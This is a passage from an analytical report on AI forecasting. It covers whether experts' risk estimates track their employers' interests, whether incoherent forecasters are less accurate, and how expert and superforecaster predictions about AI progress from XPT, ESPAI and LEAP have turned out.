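*Introducing LEAP* reports no systematic differences between the beliefs of LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. It also reports that the median expert expects much less AI progress than the leaders of frontier AI companies do. Those leaders need investors to believe in rapid progress, but they also see their companies' newest systems first, so either their interests or their knowledge could explain the difference.

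The panel could easily miss a modest effect of working in industry. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts, of whom 57 worked in industry. If the panel estimated extinction risk and its answers varied as much as ESPAI respondents' did, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, the difference between the industry experts' average and everyone else's would have a standard error of about 3.4 points. The gap would have to be at least about seven points to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

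In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among experts, 57.5% forecast a positive effect, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public. Superforecasters were the most positive, and their reputations depend on being right about many subjects, not on AI succeeding. This makes the gap between experts and the public weaker evidence that people who make a living from AI see it too favorably.

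Experts' expectations were also mixed. Most (72.7%) expected AI to make people better at solving problems, but 68.4% expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, about the same as the public's 66.7%. Experts who were defending their profession would presumably have given positive answers to both questions. The institute's summary doesn't divide these answers by employer, so we can't tell from it whether company employees were more positive than other experts.

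### Seeing benefits and risks together

The affect heuristic predicts that people who see large benefits in AI will also see small risks. We would expect the same pattern from people with a stake in AI's success, so a negative correlation between ratings of benefit and risk could come from either the heuristic or the stake.

In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate 71 possible developments in AI. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did. When the two groups judged how good or bad a development was overall, risk counted about a third as much as benefit for the experts and half as much as benefit for the public. The experts may differ from the public because they are enthusiasts, have careers to protect or know more about how the technology works.

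Evidence that one overall feeling shapes both risk and benefit ratings has to come from comparing different people's ratings of the same topic. A negative correlation between risk and benefit across topics may just reflect real differences between the topics. For example, the correlation will appear if people rate medical diagnosis by AI as useful and safe, and autonomous weapons as useless and dangerous, but those ratings may be accurate.

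ESPAI's question about HLMI covers a single topic, but its format alone creates a negative correlation between the probabilities of different outcomes. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, so giving more to one left less for the others. If people divided it at random, favoring no outcome, the correlation between any two outcomes would be −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. An analyst would need to find a considerably stronger negative correlation between the extremely good and extremely bad outcomes before attributing it to feelings or interests.

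Asking separately about a benefit and a danger that could both happen, such as cures for most cancers and a loss of control over AI, would avoid this problem.

### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

Forecasters are also accused of predicting that advanced AI will arrive just early enough for them to live to see it. Someone who hopes that AI will cure aging has a reason to want it before they die. The writer Kevin Kelly called this pattern the Maes–Garreau law, partly after the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who had noticed colleagues predicting that uploading minds to computers would become possible around the time they turned 70.

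In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive with the forecasters' life expectancies. They found no sign that the predicted dates clustered just before the forecasters were likely to die. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away. That range is convenient for forecasters in another way, because it is close enough to be exciting but too far away for them to be proved wrong soon.

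If wishful thinking leads people to predict that AI will arrive just before their own deaths, a 60-year-old should expect it about 30 years sooner than a 30-year-old does. Showing that many people expect AI within their lifetimes isn't enough, because some would expect that without any wishful thinking. For example, ESPAI's combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 24 years, and a 35-year-old who agrees will expect to be alive then.

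Grace and colleagues found no significant relationship between time in the field, a rough substitute for age, and forecasts of HLMI. This counts against a 30-year difference but is a weak test of a smaller one. The four groups they compared had 36 to 65 people each, and the median respondent had worked in their area for only five years, so the survey had few veterans to compare with newcomers. It would be better to ask respondents their age and whether they hope AI will extend their lives. That hope should bring forecast dates forward mainly among the older people who hold it.

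### People choose their employers

Even if experts' risk judgments differed greatly and reliably by employer, that wouldn't show that jobs change beliefs, because people choose jobs partly based on what they already believe. Someone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity is unlikely to enjoy making it more capable, and few people would spend a career preventing a danger they think is imaginary.

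Suppose 500 young researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, another 500 put it at 20%, and none of them ever changes their mind. If 400 of the first group and 150 of the second take jobs at AI companies, the average estimate is 6.9% inside the companies and 16% outside, a gap of about nine points that comes entirely from who took the jobs.

Selection can also hide an employer's influence on risk estimates. Some AI companies recruit people who worry about catastrophe to work on safety. If these recruits began with high estimates and their jobs then made them more complacent, the company's average could end up the same as a university's. ESPAI's equal medians for academia and industry therefore do not rule out some influence from employers.

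Experts choose which surveys to answer as well as which jobs to take. Field acknowledges that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. A participant in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computers that might have experiences of their own, made a similar point, expecting specialists in the subject to give higher estimates because of self-selection. In the same survey, AI researchers and policy experts predicted on average that their own group's median answer would be 32%, but it was 50%. They may have misjudged their colleagues, or the colleagues who took part may have been unusual.

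### Following experts when their interests change

To separate selection from influence, researchers need to know what people believed before they took a job. Sarma and colleagues point out that a panel like LEAP can track how each person's beliefs change. Researchers could compare panelists who join an AI company with similar panelists who stay where they are. If the first group's average risk estimate falls from 15% to 9% and the second group's falls from 15% to 13%, news about AI could explain two points of the first group's six-point fall, and the move could explain the other four.

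Those four points could still reflect selection if people apply to AI companies after they stop worrying. Several forecasts from before the application would help test this. If the estimates had already fallen by four points when people applied, the job didn't cause the change. The job probably did cause a drop that came only afterward, though the new employees may have learned something reassuring rather than begun to protect their income.

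Differences in share ownership could help separate those two explanations. Colleagues in the same office see much the same systems and hear the same news, but some own far more of the company's shares than others. If a jump in the share price lowers risk estimates more among employees with many shares than among those with few, shared news is a less likely explanation. The comparison would work best among people who joined in different years for similar jobs, because employees who already trusted the company may have chosen to keep more of its shares.

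The accusation that safety researchers' risk judgments follow their interests should be tested too. An AI safety fellowship with more good applicants than places could choose among them by lottery, and researchers could survey winners and losers a year later. The two groups would start with the same beliefs on average, so a later difference would be an effect of the fellowship. To find out how much of the effect came from new knowledge, the researchers could give the losers the same reading list.

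All of this would require many more people than current panels have. If individual estimates typically change by ten points from one year to the next, researchers would need about 100 people who changed jobs and 100 who didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point effect. LEAP's second survey included 57 industry professionals, and only some of them will change jobs in any year.

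## Whether incoherent forecasters are less accurate

If people who contradict themselves also tend to make less accurate forecasts, a contradiction between an expert's forecasts would be a useful warning even if nobody knew its cause. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that incoherent forecasters would score better with some coherent version of their own answers, but not that they score worse than other people. Researchers have to test that by measuring people's incoherence and comparing it with their accuracy.

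### Early studies that found no link

In the 1980s, researchers began testing whether incoherent forecasters are less accurate, and at first found little evidence of it. Wright and Ayton found only weak connections in 1987. In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) review two later studies by Wright and colleagues. In the 1988 study, more coherent people were not significantly better calibrated. In the 1994 study, self-rated snooker experts were more coherent than novices when judging the chance that at least one of two events would happen, but a person's incoherence was again unrelated to their calibration.

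Wright and colleagues argue that forecasters need coherence to be well calibrated, but that coherence alone is not enough. They compare forecasters to rulers. A meter rule that is really 99 centimeters long gives consistent but wrong measurements, while an elastic one gives a different length each time and can't be right in general. Wright and colleagues still recommend making forecasts coherent when the events are far in the future, because coherence is the only thing anyone can check.

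Collins and colleagues think the early studies were too small to rule out a link. Wright and colleagues mention 36 students in one of the 1988 experiments. With 36 people, a study would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more than half the time, and one of 0.2 almost four times out of five.

Collins and colleagues also criticize how the early studies scored coherence. The studies squared each error when scoring accuracy but averaged the raw errors when scoring coherence, so coherence errors in opposite directions could cancel out. For example, if someone's probabilities for a set of exclusive outcomes add up to 120% on one question and 80% on the next, their average error is zero, the same as for someone whose answers always add up to 100%. A study that gives both people the same coherence score is unlikely to show which of them forecasts better.

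A later study of poker players, *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, did find a link. Experts were both more coherent and more accurate than amateurs and novices, and within each group, the more coherent players tended to be more accurate. The researchers measured coherence and accuracy on different judgments, so the result doesn't simply follow from the mathematical connection between the two.

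Their explanation is that people estimate a probability by imagining a situation several times and noting how often the event happens, and that some people imagine more cases than others. In a simplified version, if an event has a 60% chance, someone who imagines five cases will typically be off by about 22 percentage points, and someone who imagines 50 by about seven. If they separately estimate the chance that the event doesn't happen, the total of their two answers will typically differ from 100% by about 31 points for the first person and 10 for the second. Imagining fewer cases therefore makes people both less accurate and less coherent. The same model predicts a positive link between coherence and accuracy in the earlier studies, but small samples would sometimes have missed it.

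Expert poker players have seen thousands of hands and learned the results. An AI expert who imagines 50 futures in which people try to control advanced AI may be coherent for the same reason they are, but has no similar experience to keep those futures realistic.

### Correcting and weighting incoherent forecasts

Other researchers have asked whether an analyst can use incoherence to improve a group's forecasts. The analyst can replace each person's answers with the nearest coherent set, give more weight to people whose answers needed less correction, or do both.

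*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd et al., 2008) presented a way to combine forecasts from people who contradict themselves or skip questions. Collins and colleagues report that it improved groups' forecasts about sports and the economy. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni et al., 2011) applied a similar method to nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from roughly 16,000 people. Giving more weight to people who seemed more credible made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than correcting the contradictions alone.

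One formula from that work turns a person's incoherence score into a weight:

weight = e^(−β × incoherence score)

The analyst chooses β, which sets how heavily to penalize incoherence. If β is zero, everyone has the same weight.

For example, Clara gives a 15% chance that AGI first arrives in the 2030s, 15% for the 2040s and 30% for the two decades together. Her answers are coherent, so her incoherence score is zero and her weight is 1. David gives the 50%, 30% and 60% from the earlier example. His incoherence score is 0.115, and his corrected answer for the two decades together is 66.7%. If β is 10, David's weight is e^(−1.15), or about 0.32, so Clara has 76% of the total weight.

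| β | Clara's share of the weight | David's share | Combined forecast for the two decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| 1 | 53% | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 76% | 24% | 39% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 30% |

The choice of β moves the combined forecast by 18 points. The formula doesn't show that Clara knows more about AI than David, so the method is worth using only if coherent people usually know more.

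Incoherent forecasters seem to be less accurate on some kinds of question. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) improved on a simple average by up to 30% by correcting people's answers for incoherence and giving more weight to the more coherent people. In *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, Fan and colleagues (2019) found that correction always made judgments more accurate, as expected from the theorem. Weighting could also help, but the benefit depended on the method and was greater on the questions used to calculate the weights than on unrelated ones.

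### Coherence as a sign of knowledge

Collins and colleagues reanalyzed the data from Karvetski's team to investigate why weighting works. In the original experiments, 58 psychology students judged statements on 60 topics. For one topic, they gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. The probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin should add up to the last one. Thirty students saw a statement from every other topic between one statement on a topic and the next, while the other 28 saw each topic's statements one after another.

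Collins and colleagues drew random groups of up to 100 from these students, sometimes picking the same student more than once. They corrected everyone's answers first, so any further improvement had to come from the weights. They measured accuracy by the distance between an answer and the truth. On a factual question, the error of a simple average equals the average of the individual errors. If the statement is true and two people answer 60% and 80%, their errors are 40 and 20 points, and their average answer of 70% is off by 30. A weighted average can do better only if it favors the person who is closer to the truth.

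In the best case, weights based on a person's incoherence on the topic in question cut the error by 21.4%, for example from an average of 30 points to about 24. Weights based on the person's incoherence on the other 59 topics brought only small gains when the linked statements were far apart, and almost none when they were together. Someone who was coherent about the moon landing probably knew who landed first, but didn't necessarily know much about the other topics.

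Weighting was more effective when the statements were spaced apart. Weighted groups then needed at least 11 members to beat unweighted ones in all 1,000 simulations, compared with 27 when the statements were together.

The reason is that people can be coherent without knowing the answer. A student who has just given Armstrong 60% and Aldrin 30% can add the two and give "one of the two" 90%. If that third question comes 60 or more statements later, the student will probably have forgotten the earlier numbers. Someone who knows the history will still answer 100%, 0% and 100%, and so will be coherent without trying.

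Someone who is confident but wrong will also be coherent. A person who is certain that Aldrin was first answers zero, 100% and 100%, and gets the same coherence score as an expert. Giving coherent people much more weight tends to favor those who are also certain, so it usually improves the group's answer but occasionally makes it much worse.

People who answer 50% because they have no idea can also look coherent, since a 50% chance for Armstrong and a 50% chance against add up to 100%. But if they also answer 50% for Aldrin and 50% for "one of the two", their answers are incoherent, because the chances for the two astronauts add up to 100% and not the 50% they gave for the pair. Karvetski's team got better results by leaving out the check that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

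Collins and colleagues also reanalyzed four experiments in which 2,858 people answered questions about an imaginary island with two species of turtle. Participants were given some probabilities, such as how common a gene was in each species, and estimated others. They could work out the right answers from the rules of probability alone, so coherence led directly to accuracy. Giving more weight to coherent participants cut the error by up to 38.0%, and a person's incoherence on one kind of estimate helped predict their accuracy on another. But four participants were coherent only by accident, because they answered 50% to everything, and under the heaviest weighting they made large groups slightly less accurate.

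Collins and colleagues expect forecasting to require both knowing what shapes events and combining that knowledge correctly. For AI forecasts about 2050, the second ability may matter more, because nobody already knows the outcome. The most coherent experts may then be those who are good at arithmetic or have extreme views. An expert who assigns zero probability to losing control of AI, and to every way it could happen, is perfectly coherent and would receive the maximum weight.

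The results on spacing also imply a tradeoff for people who run AI surveys. Asking linked questions together produces fewer contradictions and more usable forecasts, but it makes coherence a worse sign of who knows the subject. LEAP's monthly rounds already separate questions, though forecasters' views may change between rounds.

### Superforecasters and tests of forecasting skill

Researchers can also test whether people who have already proved accurate are coherent. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave reasoning problems to superforecasters, ordinary participants in the same forecasting tournaments, and undergraduates.

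One problem asked how likely a woman is to have breast cancer if she tests positive in routine screening at age 40. At that age, 1% of women screened have the disease, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 women, eight with cancer and about 95 without it will test positive, so a positive result means a 7.8% chance of cancer. The problem was answered correctly by 40% of superforecasters, 18% of ordinary forecasters and 11% of undergraduates. Superforecasters did significantly better on all five problems of this type. But superforecasters who got a problem wrong were usually about as far off as others who got it wrong, so the groups differed mainly in how many people knew Bayes' rule or thought to apply it.

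The groups didn't differ significantly on another task, which tested whether people would choose the most informative pair of facts. Mellers and colleagues then combined coherence with measures of how precisely people interpreted words such as "likely" and how sharply they distinguished "almost certain" from "almost impossible". The combined score correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in one survey and 0.60 in the other. Coherence alone would presumably have correlated less strongly.

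These comparisons don't show that coherence made superforecasters accurate. Superforecasters worked in teams, while the ordinary forecasters worked alone and had no training in probability. Superforecasters may also have learned the rules of probability from years of serious forecasting.

A questionnaire can now measure coherence separately. In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) tested how well people understand rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. People with higher scores were more accurate in three forecasting tournaments, and these scores explained differences in accuracy better than any other personal trait the researchers measured. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* also lists logical coherence among the best predictors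 of skill, along with making frequent small updates.

*Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) concludes, however, that past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than any other factor. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* therefore combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. The test takes an hour and explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy (a correlation of about 0.87). Skill at updating probabilities predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence.

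According to Telling the Future's post on an earlier version of the test, the reasoning tasks alone explained about 40% of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.63. Those tasks included spotting patterns and comparing proportions as well as applying probability rules, so that figure isn't a measure of coherence either. The test was also better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. If coherence works the same way, a contradiction in an AI expert's forecasts would be a reason to trust them less, but the absence of one would be only a weak reason to trust them more.

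### Forecasts by AI systems

AI systems are convenient to test because they can answer thousands of linked questions. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. The questions came from prediction platforms and news articles, and all concerned events after the models' training data ended. The researchers compared each forecaster's incoherence, measured by a trader's guaranteed profit, with its Brier score. Lower is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters were more accurate.

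| Check | Correlation on platform questions | Correlation on news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionals | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Complements | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Subsets | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| At least one of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on conditionals predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, but the check on total probability predicted it poorly. That is a problem for AI risk surveys, because the total probability check caught the expert who gave a 3% risk of losing control when their other answers implied 12.8%. The weak result for total probability depends on how the researchers measured incoherence, though. With another measure, based on how far the answers were from those of a forecaster who simulates the future many times, the correlation for total probability rose to 0.77 on the platform questions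 but was still only 0.06 on the news questions.

Better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, so general ability may explain part of the correlation, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. The models' error rates on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the platform and news questions, respectively. All of these correlations are imprecise because there were so few forecasters.

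Paleka and colleagues also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it coherent. For each question, a program generated linked questions, collected GPT-4o-mini's answers to all of them, and adjusted the answers until they were consistent with each other. The forecasts became more coherent on the rules the program enforced, but they did not reliably become more coherent on other rules or more accurate.

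This result is consistent with de Finetti's theorem, because the theorem concerns the total score for a set of linked questions, and the program kept only the adjusted answer to the original question. In the earlier example of 60% for an event and 60% for its opposite, changing both to 50% improves the total slightly. But if the event happens, the squared error on the original question (the event itself) rises from 0.16 to 0.25.

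Newer systems make fewer elementary mistakes. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check on complements for 58% of the platform questions. *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, a study by the company FutureSearch of nine forecasting agents built on more recent models, reports that leading agents now rarely break the rules of probability outright. FutureSearch therefore looked for forecasts that are coherent but make little sense together. For example, an agent might give an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These forecasts break no rule, but they imply that if Russia does invade such a country, there is an 88% chance that it invades Austria.

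An AI reviewer checked the agents' forecasts on questions from May and June 2026 for such conflicts and changed the numbers to remove them. Agents whose forecasts needed smaller changes tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The most accurate agent needed an average change of 0.96 percentage points per question, and the least accurate needed 2.04. The changes improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, but by no more than about 0.003, and the improvement was statistically significant for only four.

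These results are more encouraging than those from 2024, but the reviewer relied on background knowledge as well as rules. It had to know something about European politics to judge that Austria is an implausible target. The 0.85 may therefore partly reflect agreement between good agents and a well-informed reviewer. FutureSearch considers consistency the best signal available for forecasts decades ahead. That is a reasonable hope, but FutureSearch tested it only on questions that were answered within weeks or months.

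### Forecasts that conflict with their own reasons

People can also contradict themselves by giving a probability that doesn't fit their reasons. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting*, asked visitors to a London festival in June 2024 to vote on arguments for and against three predictions and then give a probability. For example, someone who mostly agreed with the arguments that England would win that summer's European football championship should have given England a higher chance of winning than the betting odds implied. The researchers removed forecasts that failed this test and averaged the rest.

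| Prediction | Market or forecasting platform | All participants | Participants whose reasons fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| England wins the championship | 20% | 38% (83 people) | 35% (27 people) |
| Labour wins a majority | 95% | 61% (54 people) | 63% (6 people) |
| Nvidia becomes the most profitable company | 80% | 60% (38 people) | 77% (6 people) |

All three averages moved toward the outside forecasts, but this is weak evidence that people with consistent reasons are more accurate. Two of the averages are based on six people. The researchers also compared the averages with the outside forecasts instead of with actual outcomes, and they had already used those forecasts to decide whose reasons fit. When they used 50% as the dividing line instead, the average for England moved slightly away from the outside forecast.

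A second experiment compared forecasts with real outcomes. Four language models judged 2,923 statements from a public forecasting site and generated arguments for and against each one. GPT-4o-mini was right 69% of the time overall and 80% of the time on the 1,716 statements where its forecast fitted its arguments, which implies about 53% on the rest. A conflict between a forecast and its arguments was a useful warning here, but conflicts may have been more common on hard questions, where any forecaster would do worse.

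This kind of check would suit AI risk panels, because LEAP and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) both collect written reasons. An expert who lists mostly arguments for danger and then gives a tiny probability may have been swayed by something other than the arguments, or may think that one reassuring argument outweighs the rest. However, people may not accept the test as fair. When Gorur and colleagues asked members of the public whether an imaginary forecaster's number fitted that forecaster's votes, their answers matched the formal test in only 96 of 184 cases.

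### How experts' AI forecasts have turned out

Coherence can't be compared with accuracy on AI questions until some of those questions have answers. The XPT supplies the best-documented set. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned in 2022 to what later happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
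|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Domain experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, where the domain experts were further off. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

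Domain experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and carbon capture. Enthusiasm for their own subject could explain this, but the experts' forecasts were closer to the truth for AI and further from it for carbon capture. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

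One forecast about mathematics in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) also looks too cautious. In 2023, respondents' combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems within 27 years. In November 2026, three years later, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. This early success doesn't by itself refute the forecast, which allowed for a solution before the 27 years were up. But if the 50% were spread evenly over that period, the first three years would get only about 6%.

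More recent forecasts have had mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts of benchmark scores with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best system reached 40.7%. For Cybench, the test of hacking skills, the median was 20 points too low. Even forecasters who know the evidence well can evidently make such errors. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), a METR researcher writes that predictions they had made about software engineering in mid-January already looked much too conservative a few weeks later.

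LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon are especially useful because they are linked. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours in spring 2026, and the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos, so the public's median forecast was already too low with more than seven months left in the year.

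The experts also gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Their medians imply that it would double about every seven months as it rose from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, then only about every two and a half years until it reached eight hours at the start of 2030. The two medians are compatible, since progress could slow down, and they may not describe any one expert. Still, an interviewer could ask experts why they expected such a sharp slowdown right after 2026. Superforecasters, whose median date for eight hours was 2028, expected a milder one.

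Later evidence suggests that no slowdown had begun. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of tasks. That figure is for 50% success, so it isn't directly comparable to LEAP's forecasts. But if the horizon at 80% success grew at the same pace after May, it passed eight hours in about October 2026, more than three years before the experts' median date.

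Most of these resolved questions concern benchmarks, and success on them is little evidence of whether people will be able to control AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that AI systems do worse on messier ones. An expert who predicts test scores well may have no special insight into how companies and governments will manage AI systems.

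### Whether accurate forecasters see more risk

The XPT organizers tested whether accurate forecasters saw more or less danger in AI than inaccurate ones did. A difference would have been a reason to trust one side of the long-run debate. They divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

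The tournament would probably have revealed a strong link between skill and risk estimates, but it might have missed a modest one. Telling the Future estimates that it takes about 100 questions to separate skill from luck, and only 38 of the tournament's questions have answers. If half of the variation in participants' scores was due to luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.21, and a study of 169 people would fail to detect it about one time in five.

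One of the questions due to resolve in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance, and superforecasters gave it 1%.

No one appears to have tested whether people who are more coherent about AI also forecast it more accurately. An analyst could make a first attempt with the XPT data. Participants estimated the risk of extinction from AI and from all causes, by 2030 and by 2100, so the analyst could score how far each person's answers broke the subset rule and compare this with their accuracy. However, the rule is easy to follow, and most participants may have broken it rarely or never. The four AI results in the table are also too few and too similar to measure anyone's skill, because a person who expected rapid progress in language models would have done well on all of them. For now, the analyst would have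 to use all 38 questions, including those on hydrogen and carbon capture, and would learn mostly about forecasting in general.
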